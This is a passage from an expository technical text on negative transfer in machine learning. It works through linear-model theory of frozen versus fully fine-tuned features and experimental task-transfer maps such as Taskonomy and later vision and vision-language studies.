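Suppose the packing shed takes 500 measurements of every apple. The source task is to predict the apple's sugar content, and the target task is to predict its firmness. In the model of Tahir and colleagues, each label is a weighted sum of the measurements plus random noise. Call the source and target weights $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$, each scaled to length 1. The inputs follow the same normal distribution in both tasks, so the tasks differ only in the angle $\theta$ between $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$, where $\cos\theta = \beta_s \cdot \beta_t$. The tasks are identical at 0°, and at 90° the sugar weights are no use for predicting firmness.

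The network is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another:

$$f(x) = x^\top W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L$$

A deep linear network lacks the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between layers, so it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. Its hidden layers still learn features, and how they learn can be analyzed mathematically. Pretraining starts from weights very close to zero and uses unlimited source data.

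Under these conditions the network learns the source task perfectly but retains no other information about the input. In a network with two layers, a matrix $W$ followed by a column of output weights $w$, training in very small steps leaves $W^\top W - ww^\top$ unchanged. This quantity starts near zero because the weights do, so at the end of pretraining $W^\top W \approx ww^\top$. The right-hand side has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row), so $W$ must have rank one too. Since $Ww$ has to equal $\beta_s$, the one direction that survives in $W$ is $\beta_s$. Every hidden unit then computes a multiple of the predicted sugar content, and the other 499 directions are lost from the features. In deeper networks the same argument applies to one matrix at a time, starting from the output layer.

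### Retraining only the last layer

A developer who freezes these features and retrains the output layer can only choose a multiple of the sugar prediction. The target rule splits into a part along $\beta_s$, with length $\cos\theta$, and a perpendicular part with length $\sin\theta$. The second part is out of reach, and it leaves an error of $\sin^2\theta$ however much target data there is. Estimating the right multiple from $n$ noisy examples adds a little more:

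$$R_{\text{last}} = \sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n-2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The unreachable part of the target appears next to $\sigma^2$ because it acts like extra noise for a model that can't express that part. In this solvable model, feature overlap is exactly $\cos^2\theta$.

The error from scratch depends on $\gamma = n/d$, the number of target examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

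$$R_{\text{scratch}} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma) + \dfrac{\gamma\sigma^2}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

With fewer examples than dimensions, many rules fit the data perfectly, and training from near-zero weights finds the one with the smallest weights. On average it captures a share $\gamma$ of the target and misses the rest, which gives the term $1-\gamma$. The other term is the error from fitting noise, and it is the only one left once the examples outnumber the dimensions.

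The table shows this for 500 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.04. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The last column gives the angle at which the two methods have equal error. Pretraining hurts at any larger angle up to 90°.

| Target examples | From scratch | Last layer, 30° | Last layer, 60° | Last layer, 90° | Break-even angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 64° |
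| 300 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 43° |
| 600 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 27° |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 12° |

With 100 target examples, pretraining helps slightly even when the target task is at 60°. With 1,000 examples and the same pretrained model, a target at 30° does six times worse than a network trained from scratch. The frozen features limit how low the error can go, while more target data keeps lowering the error from scratch until it is below that limit. The more target data a developer has, the closer the target task must be to the original task for frozen features to help.

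The trend is interrupted when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. There, the network trained from scratch has barely enough data to determine its weights, and fitting the noise makes them very inaccurate. At 490 examples its error is 1.98, so pretraining lowers the error even at 90°, where the old feature is useless. For a target at 60°, pretraining helps up to about 130 examples, hurts until about 470, helps again around 500 and hurts from about 530 onwards.

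Tahir and colleagues showed in simulations that the false gain vanishes if the fresh network is trained with a well-chosen penalty on large weights. With the best penalty, the standard theory of such regression gives the fresh network an error of about 0.19 at 490 examples. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) uses the optimally penalized model as its baseline, since no method that uses only the target data has a lower average error in its setting. Transfer from overparameterized models beats this baseline only with enough of them. A penalty doesn't help the pretrained network, however. In the model with one surviving feature, it shrinks the only useful part of the prediction, and at 30° with ample data, a penalty of strength 1 raises the error from 0.25 to 0.44.

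### Training every layer

Full fine-tuning behaves differently, because the features can change. Training moves the first layer only along directions that appear in the target examples. With 100 examples in 500 dimensions, 400 directions remain that no example touches. A fresh network has weights of almost zero there, and the pretrained one keeps the weights of the source rule. So the final rule is the one learned from scratch plus a leftover piece of $\beta_s$, and the error becomes

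$$R_{\text{fine-tune}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{scratch}} + (1-\gamma)(1 - 2\cos\theta) & \gamma \le 1 \\ R_{\text{scratch}} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

Pretraining helps when the angle $\theta$ between the source and target rules is below 60° ($\cos\theta = \tfrac12$) and hurts when it is above, whatever the noise or the number of examples. In the directions that training leaves untouched, predicting zero gives an error equal to the squared length of the target rule there. Predicting with the source rule gives an error equal to the squared length of the difference between the two rules, which is $2 - 2\cos\theta$ times as large, so the two errors are equal at 60°.

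With 100 target examples, the fine-tuned network has an error of 0.22 at 30°, 0.81 at 60° and 1.61 at 90°, against 0.81 from scratch. With 1,000 examples, the error is 0.04 at every angle, because the examples determine the whole rule and the starting point no longer has any effect. When data are scarce, fine-tuning every layer does more harm than using frozen features, but that harm ends when the data cover every direction.

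The same formula gives the number of target examples needed to redirect a pretrained model. Without noise, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 85 examples at 20°, 313 at 30°, 450 at 60° and 475 at 90°, compared with 450 when training from scratch. The number rises quickly at small angles and then flattens, much as in Chen and Feng's formula. The worst possible source, a rule pointing in exactly the opposite direction, requires only 38 more examples than training from scratch. The theoretical model assumes training to convergence, so it doesn't estimate the training time that the exponential time law describes.

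These figures assume that pretraining learned the source rule exactly. When source data are limited and noisy, the network also inherits errors from pretraining, so the target must be closer to the source for transfer to help. If the source labels have a noise variance of 0.04, the break-even angle is 59° with 1,000 source examples but 46° with 550. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern in other linear and nonlinear models, where transfer helps when source data are plentiful but can harm when they are scarce.

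The 60° threshold also turns up in a quite different kind of network. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, studied extremely wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed features. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two target functions, the error after training on task A and then task B, relative to training on B alone, is approximately

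$$\frac{E_{A \to B}}{E_B} \approx 2(1 - \rho)$$

This is the same $2 - 2\cos\theta$ as in the noise-free linear network, with $\rho$ in place of $\cos\theta$, so pretraining helps when $\rho$ is above one half. The formula holds only when task A has far more examples than task B, the labels have no noise, and both tasks have the same input distribution.

It also requires both tasks to use the same output unit. In the lazy regime, training one output has no effect on another. A developer who replaces the output layer, as the packing shed did, would therefore get no transfer, good or bad.

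Karakida and Akaho found that pretraining can hurt even when the two tasks are identical, if task A had far fewer examples than task B. The pretrained network's error is then about $1/(1-\gamma_A)$ times that of a network trained from scratch, where $\gamma_A$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the network and the number of task A examples. (This $\gamma_A$ isn't the ratio of examples to dimensions used above.) At $\gamma_A = 0.25$, the pretrained network has a third more error. Both errors shrink towards zero as the task B data grow, but their ratio doesn't approach 1. They derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't rigorous in general, though their simulations agree closely with its predictions.

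### Distant data, shared features

In the model of Tahir and colleagues, a distance that compares only inputs is zero at every angle, as it was for the orchard task. Looking at inputs and labels together doesn't rescue the idea. For two rules $f$ and $g$ with the same noise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert f - g \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

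For any source rule $f$, one can choose the target $g = -\alpha f$ and make this divergence as large as one likes by increasing $\alpha$. But $g$ is still a multiple of $f$, so a network that has learned the feature for $f$ needs to learn only one new number. This is their theorem that transfer can succeed between data distributions that are arbitrarily far apart. They also state it for the Dudley metric, but that metric can't exceed 2, so the claim can't hold there as written.

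With a noise variance of 0.04, a target at 90° to the source has a divergence of 25, and a target that exactly reverses the source has a divergence of 50. But retraining the last layer on 100 examples gives an error of 0.0004 on the reversed target and 1.01 on the target at 90°. The theorem shows that a large divergence doesn't imply bad transfer. It doesn't settle whether distances between datasets are a useful rough guide in practice, where targets are rarely exact multiples of the source.

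Shared features aren't enough either if the training method can't exploit them. On the same reversed task with 100 examples, the formula for fine-tuning every layer gives an error of 3.21, four times the error from scratch. Weights along the untouched directions keep their old sign, which is the opposite of what the reversed task needs. The error with frozen features depends on the angle through $\cos^2\theta$, which is the same for a rule and its reverse, while the error with full fine-tuning depends on $\cos\theta$, which changes sign when the rule is reversed.

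Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, dropped the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions. For a single-layer model without label noise, they give the error after fine-tuning as

$$R = \big\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} P_\perp (\theta_T - \theta_S) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$ are the source and target weights, $P_\perp$ picks out the directions that the target examples don't cover, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. A difference between the tasks costs nothing where the target data cover it, and little where the inputs hardly vary.

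They tested this with 1,000 dimensions, 50 of which varied five times as much as the rest. They kept the length of $\theta_T - \theta_S$ fixed and placed the whole difference either in the 50 strong directions or in the 950 weak ones. With very few examples, a difference in the weak directions did less damage. With more examples, the ranking reversed, because the model soon corrected a difference in the strong directions and its error dropped to zero well before 1,000 examples. Two targets at the same distance from the source can thus have quite different errors after transfer, and which error is lower depends on the amount of data.

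In a deep linear network, the leftover piece of the source rule shrinks or grows to match the scale of the target. When the source and target rules have equal length, the inputs are evenly spread and there is no noise, the scaling factor is 1, which recovers the formula for fine-tuning every layer. If the target is ten times the source rule, pretraining a single-layer model reduces error by only 19 percent compared with training from scratch, because the starting weights are a tenth of what they should be. Shachaf and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, one example is enough to reach zero error on this target.

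### The jump in the best strategy

A sharper-looking transition appears when a developer copies individual weights. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, analysed a single layer whose labels are a fixed function $\varphi$ of a weighted sum. Their method copies a random share $\delta$ of the source weights, freezes them, and trains the rest on the target. The similarity $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two tasks' true weights. With squared error, no penalty on weights, and more examples than weights in both tasks, copying helps only if $\rho$ exceeds

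$$\rho_c = 1 - \frac{K}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_t - 1} - \frac{1}{\alpha_s - 1}\right), \qquad K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2(z)] - \mathbb{E}^2[z\varphi(z)]}{\mathbb{E}^2[z\varphi(z)]}$$

where $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$ are the numbers of source and target examples per weight, and $z$ is a standard normal variable. $K$ compares the part of the label that no weighted sum can fit with the part that one can. It plays the role of noise. If the label is exactly a weighted sum, $K$ is zero and the threshold is 1, because enough target data then reveal the rule perfectly and any copied error is a loss.

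Suppose $\varphi$ keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so $K = 1$, and the source has ten examples per weight. With two target examples per weight, the threshold is 0.56, an angle of 56°. It rises to 0.81 (36°) with three and 0.93 (21°) with five. Here too, the more target data there is, the closer the two tasks must be for copying to help. When the target has more examples than the source, the threshold exceeds 1 and copying never helps.

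At the threshold, the best share to copy jumps from none of the weights to all of them. Dhifallah and Lu found the same jump numerically with other loss functions and with a penalty on the weights. This is a phase transition in the best strategy, but copying everything and copying nothing give the same error at the threshold, so the error of the better option changes with similarity without a sudden jump. Their other method, which pulls the target weights towards the source weights without fixing them, gave the lowest error at moderate similarity. At very low similarity, training from scratch was best.

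### Partly shared features

Real tasks are more likely to share some features than to differ only by an angle. Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2021), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, built a model of tasks that share some features, called the correlated hidden manifold model. Each example starts as a short list of hidden numbers. A set of generative features turns the list into a long input, much like an image, and a separate rule turns the same list into a label. The idea comes from measurements of real data such as MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels but seem to vary in only about 15 independent ways.

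In this model, a two-layer network learns the source task, and then its first layer is frozen while the second trains on the target task. The target can differ from the source in several ways. It can replace some generative features or blur them with noise, which resembles a change of style. It can keep the inputs but change the labelling rule, as when the same handwritten digits are sorted into odd and even and then into large and small. It can also add or drop features, which makes the task more or less complex. Here the features come from a nonlinear network, and the theory predicts the average error, not the worst case. When the tasks have little in common, features left at random values can give lower error than the transferred ones.

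Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, used this data model and tied the target network's first layer to the source network's with a spring of adjustable strength. Zero strength means training from scratch, and infinite strength means frozen features. The source had 800 examples and the target 200. With a tenth of the features replaced, the error fell steadily as the spring got stronger, so freezing was best. With half replaced, freezing did no better than training from scratch, and a spring of medium strength gave a slight improvement. The benefit of transfer faded as the hidden layer became very wide relative to the number of examples. At a width of about ten times the number of source examples, the gain was under 2 percent. This is the lazy regime again, and with a new output layer,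 pretraining leaves nothing to reuse.

Tahir and colleagues ran a related test on two-layer nonlinear networks. The target was a sum of 100 hidden units, and the source was the same sum with some units removed. After pretraining, they calculated how much of the target the learned features could not express, which sets a floor on the error when those features are frozen. The measured error of networks trained from scratch fell roughly as $n^{-1.18}$ with the number $n$ of target examples. They predicted that frozen features would begin to hurt where this error dropped below the floor, and the prediction became more accurate as the target data grew. Feature overlap therefore predicts where transfer turns from help to harm outside the linear model too, at least when one knows the true target function and can compute the overlap.

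Overlap depends on both the source task and how the network was trained. When 90 percent of the target's units were missing from the source, a network free to specialise during pretraining transferred badly for nearly every amount of target data. Networks held closer to their random starting weights kept more varied features, and the best of them showed no negative transfer.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, traced this kind of effect to the initial weights. They studied diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, one per layer. Many rules fit a small target dataset, and fine-tuning finds the one with the lowest total penalty. Pretraining lowers the penalty on inputs that the source task used. For example, when the overall initial scale is 0.01, split evenly between the layers, and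 the new output weights start at zero, their formula gives a weight of 0.5 a penalty of about 0.06 on an input that had a weight of 1 in the source task, and 0.74 on an input that the source task did not use. If the first layer instead starts at zero and the new output weights are non-zero, the penalty is the same for both inputs, and pretraining has no effect on the result.

The network learns the same source rule however its initial weights are split between the layers. Two networks can therefore give identical answers on the source task but differ in how well they transfer, so no distance computed from the two tasks alone can predict transfer correctly for both. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initial settings affected fine-tuning in image networks and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

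### What the models leave out

The simplification that matters most is the narrow source task. Training on one output produces one feature, so even a target at 30° can suffer. A network pretrained on a thousand kinds of object, or on a large part of the internet, has to keep many features. If pretraining left 100 random directions out of 500, they would capture on average a fifth of an unrelated target's squared length, compared with a five-hundredth for a single direction. Shachaf and colleagues suggest pretraining on several source tasks for this reason. Harm therefore probably sets in more slowly for broadly pretrained systems than it does in these models, which can't show how close broad pretraining would come to target-neutral capacity.

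Most of these models also keep the inputs the same and change only the rule, whereas moving from photographs to X-rays changes both. The linear models can't combine old features nonlinearly into new ones, which may be much of what a large network gains from its depth. They also don't include prompts, or pretraining data that already contain examples of the target task. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) gives conditions for help and harm when a new network inherits only part of the old one's weights. This is common, but the models above mostly assume that the network inherits all of the weights or none.

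The linear networks also never lose plasticity. Training always reaches the best fit to the target data, so full fine-tuning matches training from scratch once the examples outnumber the dimensions. The networks that Achille and colleagues first trained on blurred images did not recover in that way. Such lasting harm in a fully fine-tuned network must come from something the linear models leave out, such as a poor local solution or units that have stopped responding.

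## Controlled experiments: training every pair of vision tasks

Real tasks have no known angle between them, so to learn how well one task prepares a network for another, researchers have to train the network on the first, retrain it on the second and measure the result. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) did this for 26 vision tasks, testing up to 25 starting points for each target, and mapped which tasks make good sources for which others. Its networks are small by current standards, and the study matters now mainly because later ones copied or corrected its design.

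### One set of photographs, 26 tasks

Zamir and colleagues collected 4 million photographs of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings, each labeled for every task. Some tasks concern geometry, such as estimating how far away each pixel is (depth) or which way each patch of surface faces (surface normals). Others concern meaning, such as naming the kind of room. Four tasks, including restoring color to a gray picture and solving a jigsaw of the image, were used only as sources.

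Because the tasks share their photographs, any difference in how well they transfer comes from what the networks learned to predict.

In the first of four stages, the researchers trained a separate network for each task on 120,000 of the photographs. Each network has a large encoder, which turns a photograph into features, and a smaller decoder, which turns the features into an answer. The encoder has the same design for every task.

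For each pair of source and target tasks, they then froze the source's encoder and trained a small two-layer readout network to do the target task from the encoder's features. They trained the readouts on 1,000 to 16,000 photographs, 8 to 120 times fewer than the original networks had. The main results use 16,000.

The readout is small so that it succeeds only if the information is easy to extract from the features. The photograph contains whatever the features contain, so with a powerful enough readout and plenty of data, the raw image would be the best source for every task. The test is close to the last-layer retraining in the solvable models, except that a two-layer readout can compute somewhat more than a weighted sum.

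A readout can also combine features from several encoders. With 25 sources, there are 2,300 possible sets of three for each target, so the researchers tried only combinations of each target's five best single sources. The full set of experiments involved about 3,000 transfers and took 47,886 GPU hours, or five and a half years on one GPU, which explains the appeal of transferability scores.

### From win rates to affinities

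The third stage deals with an awkward fact about the results, which is that errors on different tasks have different units. An error in depth and an error in naming rooms have no common scale. Stretching each task's errors to run from 0 to 1 doesn't fix this, because the quality of the output may change quickly with the error on one task and slowly on another. Zamir and colleagues therefore kept only the order. For each target, they took every two sources $i$ and $j$ and counted how often each gave the better result on a test photograph:

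$$w_{ij} = \frac{\text{share of photographs on which } i \text{ beats } j}{\text{share of photographs on which } j \text{ beats } i}$$

Suppose the target is depth, and the sources are surface normals, edges and colorization. In this invented case, normals beat edges on 75 percent of the photographs, edges beat colorization on 75 percent, and normals beat colorization on 80 percent. The odds are then 3, 3 and 4 to 1:

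| | Normals | Edges | Colorization | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normals | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Edges | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Colorization | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.12 |

The last column comes from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, an operations research method for turning pairwise comparisons into one ranking. It takes the principal eigenvector of the matrix of odds and scales its entries to add up to 1. With three sources, a shortcut is to multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root, which gives 2.29, 1.00 and 0.44. Dividing these by their total gives the affinities.

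The odds in the example are slightly inconsistent. If normals beat edges by 3 to 1 and edges beat colorization by 3 to 1, one might expect normals to beat colorization by 9 to 1, not 4 to 1. Odds of 9 to 1 would have given affinities of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The eigenvector is a compromise between the conflicting odds.

### Choosing sources on a budget

The last stage chooses which networks to train in full when someone wants many tasks solved but has a labeling budget for only a few. Zamir and colleagues wrote this as an integer program with yes-or-no choices about which tasks to train in full and which transfers to use. The program maximizes the sum of the affinities, weighted by how much the user cares about each target. It can use a transfer only if all its sources have fully trained networks, and it must choose exactly one transfer for each target and keep the labels within the budget.

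We can add two more invented targets to the depth affinities above. Room layout has affinities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for normals, edges and colorization, and keypoints (distinctive spots in the image) have affinities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Across the three targets, the affinities sum to 1.21 for normals and 1.37 for edges. With a budget of one source, the program therefore picks edges, even though normals are the better source for two of the three targets. With a budget of two, it picks both.

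### What the map got right

Zamir and colleagues judged the resulting choices by two win rates. Gain is the share of test photographs on which the transferred network beats a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Quality is the share on which it beats a network trained on all 120,000 photographs. At 50 percent, the two networks are tied.

They also tested tasks as unplanned targets, giving one task 16,000 labelled photographs and letting every other task serve as a source. The errors are in each task's own units. Egomotion is the camera's movement between pictures.

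| Target | Gain | Quality | Error from scratch | Error after transfer | Error with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface normals | 97% | 6% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Scene classification | 80% | 15% | 3.30 | 2.63 | 2.23 |
| Object classification | 79% | 34% | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.26 |
| Room layout | 80% | 36% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Egomotion | 79% | 59% | 8.60 | 6.85 | 7.32 |

Transfer beat training from scratch on all of these, and on egomotion it also beat the network trained on seven times as much data. Win rates can be misleading, as the surface normals row shows. The transferred network lost to the fully trained one on 94 percent of the photographs but closed about 70 percent of the gap in average error.

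The same experiment tested a popular source, frozen features from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. These features helped with classification, giving an error on scenes of 2.76, against 3.30 for training from scratch. They did worse than training from scratch on surface normals (an error of 0.30 against 0.22), occlusion edges, curvature and semantic segmentation (naming the class of every pixel). The features came from a late layer, which probably keeps little information about where things are in the picture. So they helped on targets similar to the task they were trained on and hurt on geometric ones, as expected from the models of frozen features.

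To check that the choice of source matters, Zamir and colleagues compared their plan with many random plans that had the same budget, and theirs performed much better. Random plans are a weak baseline, so the result shows that sources differ a lot but not that one needs thousands of transfers to pick a good one.

Taskonomy ran a better test by checking whether the ranking holds on other photographs. It ranked all the tasks as sources for scene classification and object classification on the indoor images, then fine-tuned the same networks on two outside datasets, Places (scenes) and ImageNet (objects). The ranking by accuracy had a correlation of 0.857 with the predicted ranking on Places and 0.823 on ImageNet, where 1 means an identical order. This supports the map, but the test covers only two targets, both classification, and reuses the same source networks.

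The map also barely changed when the researchers varied the readouts' training data 16-fold and the size of the networks fourfold.

Taskonomy's best-known surprise is that surface normals transfer better to depth than depth does to normals. One would expect the reverse, because normals can be computed from an exact depth map by taking differences between neighboring pixels, whereas recovering depth from normals means adding up slopes across the whole image and still leaves the overall distance unknown. A formula linking two tasks can therefore be a poor guide to how well networks transfer between them.

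### What the ranking hides

The affinities don't reflect the size of a win. Suppose normals give a depth error of 0.100 on every photograph and edges give 0.101. Normals win every time, and since Zamir and colleagues capped win rates at 99.9 percent, the odds are 999 to 1. The odds would be the same if edges gave an error of 10. In the budget example, edges won because of their 0.8 on keypoints, but that figure could come from differences too small to notice.

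Scaling the affinities to add up to 1 for each target also loses information, though less obviously. A target that every source serves well gets the same total as one that every source serves badly, so the map can't show that a task is far from all the others. Such tasks are the most interesting ones for testing whether the difficulty of redirecting a model rises steeply with distance.

The map therefore ranks sources for a given target, as intended, but it does not show how the data or training needed changes with the distance between tasks. Training readouts on different amounts of target data is a step towards measuring this, but the ranking discards the size of the performance differences between sources for each amount. The readouts were also trained on frozen features, and full fine-tuning can behave quite differently.

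Taskonomy's map is also limited because all its photographs show the insides of buildings. The packing shed can't use it to compare moving a model to images of apples with moving it to X-rays.

### Changing the photographs as well

Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2021) varied the images as well as the tasks in *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains*. They ran more than 2,000 transfers among 20 datasets. The images came from seven domains (consumer photos, driving, aerial, underwater, indoor, synthetic and close-up). The four types of task were semantic segmentation, object detection (drawing boxes around things), keypoint detection (here, finding the joints of people and dogs) and depth estimation.

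Each network first learned ImageNet classification, then the source task, then the target task, and every layer kept training throughout. The baseline skipped the middle step and went straight from ImageNet to the target. Their measure of success is the percentage change

$$r = 100\left(\frac{m_{\text{source}}}{m_{\text{ImageNet}}} - 1\right)$$

where $m$ is the usual score for the target task, with and without the extra source. If the score is 40 from ImageNet alone and 50 with the source added, $r$ is 25. This keeps the size of the effect, which Taskonomy discarded. They treated anything within 2 percent of zero as no effect.

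When the source and target shared both the image domain and the type of task, 69 percent of the pairs showed a gain. When they shared neither, 5 percent showed a gain and 79 percent showed a loss. The examples below are all segmentation tasks with few target images, 150 in the first three rows and 1,000 for COCO. Mensink and colleagues also trained a network from random weights on each target, and the last column gives its score relative to the same baseline.

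| Source | Target | With the extra source | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet (indoor) | SUN RGB-D (indoor) | +61% | −66% |
| COCO (consumer) | SUN RGB-D (indoor) | +60% | −66% |
| Mapillary (driving) | Berkeley Deep Drive (driving) | +29% | −41% |
| SUN RGB-D (indoor) | COCO (consumer) | −10% | −77% |
| ScanNet (indoor) | Pascal VOC (consumer) | −31% | −84% |

The last row is a case of negative transfer by the study's baseline, which is ImageNet pretraining alone. Training on indoor scans after ImageNet left the network 31 percent worse than that baseline at labelling consumer photos. But a network trained from scratch was 84 percent worse than the baseline, so the one trained on indoor scans still scored more than four times as high. In all the segmentation transfers with few target images, a bad source removed only part of the pretrained network's advantage over training from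 scratch.

Aerial photographs are the clearest example of a target that no other kind of data covers well. For the aerial dataset iSAID, all 16 single sources hurt, including the other aerial one, which is far smaller. The losses ran from 7 to 20 percent, while training from scratch lost 52 percent. On this evidence, a poorly matched source causes a moderate and fairly uniform loss, with no sharp drop. These are losses in score at a fixed number of images, however, and the study doesn't report how many more aerial photographs would have made up for them.

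More target data weakened all these effects. At least one source beat ImageNet for 85 percent of the targets when there were few target images, and for 56 percent with the full datasets. ImageNet pretraining still beat training from scratch by 5 to 46 percent on the full segmentation datasets.

The type of task also mattered, though the counts are small. With few target images, all seven transfers in both directions between segmentation and keypoint detection within a domain did harm, while all three from object detection to keypoint detection helped.

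The gains are relative to a baseline, so they depend on which baseline is used. Mensink and colleagues repeated some experiments after replacing ImageNet classification with self-supervised pretraining, which learns from the same pictures without their labels. The new baseline was a little better at segmentation, while the networks also trained on an extra source performed about as well as before. The measured gains therefore shrank, and a few turned into losses.

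### A one-way distance

To measure how far apart two sets of images are, they ran each image through a network that turns it into 720 numbers. For every target image $t$ they found the most similar source image $s$ and averaged the distances:

$$D(T \mid S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} \min_{s}\, d(f_t, f_s)$$

Here $f$ is an image's list of numbers and $d$ is the straight-line distance. The measure depends on direction. Consumer photos include streets and living rooms, so nearly every driving or indoor image has a close match among them, but many consumer photos, such as one of a plate of food, have no close match among driving images. The large gain from using COCO as a source for SUN RGB-D, and the loss in the opposite direction, fit this pattern.

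They then tested which direction matters, using only 1,500 images or fewer from each source so that the size of the datasets couldn't explain the result. They compared the order of the distances with the order of the transfer gains, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

| How to match the images | Correlation with gains |
|---|---|
| Each target image to its closest source image | 0.42 |
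| Each source image to its closest target image | 0.06 |
| Average of the two | 0.27 |
| One-to-one matching of the two sets | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.42 means the distance orders about 71 percent of comparisons correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reverse matching orders about 53 percent correctly. So a source should include the target's domain, and it hardly matters how much else it includes.

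This distance doesn't come from transfer results, so it avoids some of the circularity of Taskonomy's affinities. It doesn't avoid all of it, because the 720 numbers come from a segmentation network trained on seven of the study's own datasets. The 71 percent is also modest, leaving plenty of variation that the look of the images doesn't explain, and a rank correlation again can't show how steeply the gain falls.

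### Does a broad source pay a price?

Mensink and colleagues also used the network trained on those seven datasets as a source. With few target images, it beat ImageNet as a source on all ten segmentation targets it hadn't already seen, by between 5 and 73 percent. In seven of the ten cases, though, the largest source from the target's own domain was clearly better, with 29 percent against 21 on Berkeley Deep Drive, for example. The seven-dataset network was clearly better only on SUN RGB-D, where it had learned from both consumer photos and indoor scans.

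So breadth carries a small penalty, which is worth accepting when the target isn't known in advance. Broad sources also tend to be large, which makes it hard to separate the benefits of breadth and size. Within a domain and task type, 60 percent of transfers from a larger dataset to a smaller one helped, compared with 5 percent in the other direction. But most of the pattern remained when every source had at most 1,500 images. Mapillary, a driving dataset gathered across all continents, was still generally a better source than datasets from India, the United States or Germany alone.

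This is some of the better evidence that a pretrained system can come close to target-neutral capacity, and Mensink and colleagues take it as support for pretraining on one huge mixed dataset. But they also found that a broad source works well because it contains the target's domain. How well a broad system performs on a target outside its training data is a separate question, and iSAID is a single, fairly mild test of it.

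### Maps of current models

Later researchers tried to find further uses for the map. According to *T2T-VICL* (2025), a system called TTNet (2019) used the correlations between tasks to predict the weights of a network for a new task without any target labels. Others built similar tables for language tasks. Vision models now typically answer questions about images in words, so a single network already does all the tasks, and researchers can test it on a new task without a readout.

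In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained on one of 13 perception tasks at a time, then tested each fine-tuned model on all 13 with no further training. The results show how training on one task affects performance on the others. They don't show how much training it would take to redirect the model to another task, because the model never trains on that target task.

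They wanted to keep the size of each effect while allowing for how much room for improvement the model had. Their measure divides the change in accuracy by the distance to a perfect score:

$$\mu = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{100 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

An increase in accuracy from 90 to 93 percent scores 0.30, an increase from 40 to 50 scores 0.17, and a drop from 98 to 97 scores −0.50. Gains can't exceed 1, but losses can be far larger. On a 200-question test, a model that goes from one wrong answer to all wrong scores −199. An average loss may therefore depend mostly on whichever task the model was already good at, so Sachdeva and colleagues report gains and losses separately.

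Average gains grew with model size, while losses showed no consistent trend. The 32-billion-weight model had a group of nine tasks in which fine-tuning on any one improved the other eight. The largest such groups in the smaller models had three or four tasks. This agrees with Gao and Chaudhari's finding that a larger network had a shorter path between every pair of tasks. But all 13 tasks are multiple-choice, so part of the shared improvement could come from practice with the format rather than better perception.

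They also used the map to choose training data for targets with no data of their own. Mixtures of data from the highest-scoring sources beat random mixtures. For two targets, jigsaws and locating objects, they also beat training on the target task itself. They tried this only on the 7-billion-weight model and call the results preliminary.

*OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the map more directly for BAGEL, a model that both answers questions about images and produces images. Its 19 source tasks each produce an image, such as a depth map or a picture with a missing patch filled in, and many come from Taskonomy. The 25 target tasks are kinds of question about images, such as counting objects or judging distances. BAGEL trained on about 50,000 examples of one source task, then on 50,000 general questions and answers about images. The baseline trained only on the questions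 and answers.

The gains are in percentage points of accuracy, so their size survives, and they are small:

| Source | Target | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing patches | Ordering parts of an image | 7.2 |
| Jigsaw | Ordering parts of an image | 6.8 |
| Depth (straight-line distance) | Judging distances in 3D | 3.8 |
| Surface normals | Judging distances in 3D | 3.4 |
| Locating objects | Counting | 2.5 |
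| Outlining regions by 3D shape | Naming categories | 1.2 |

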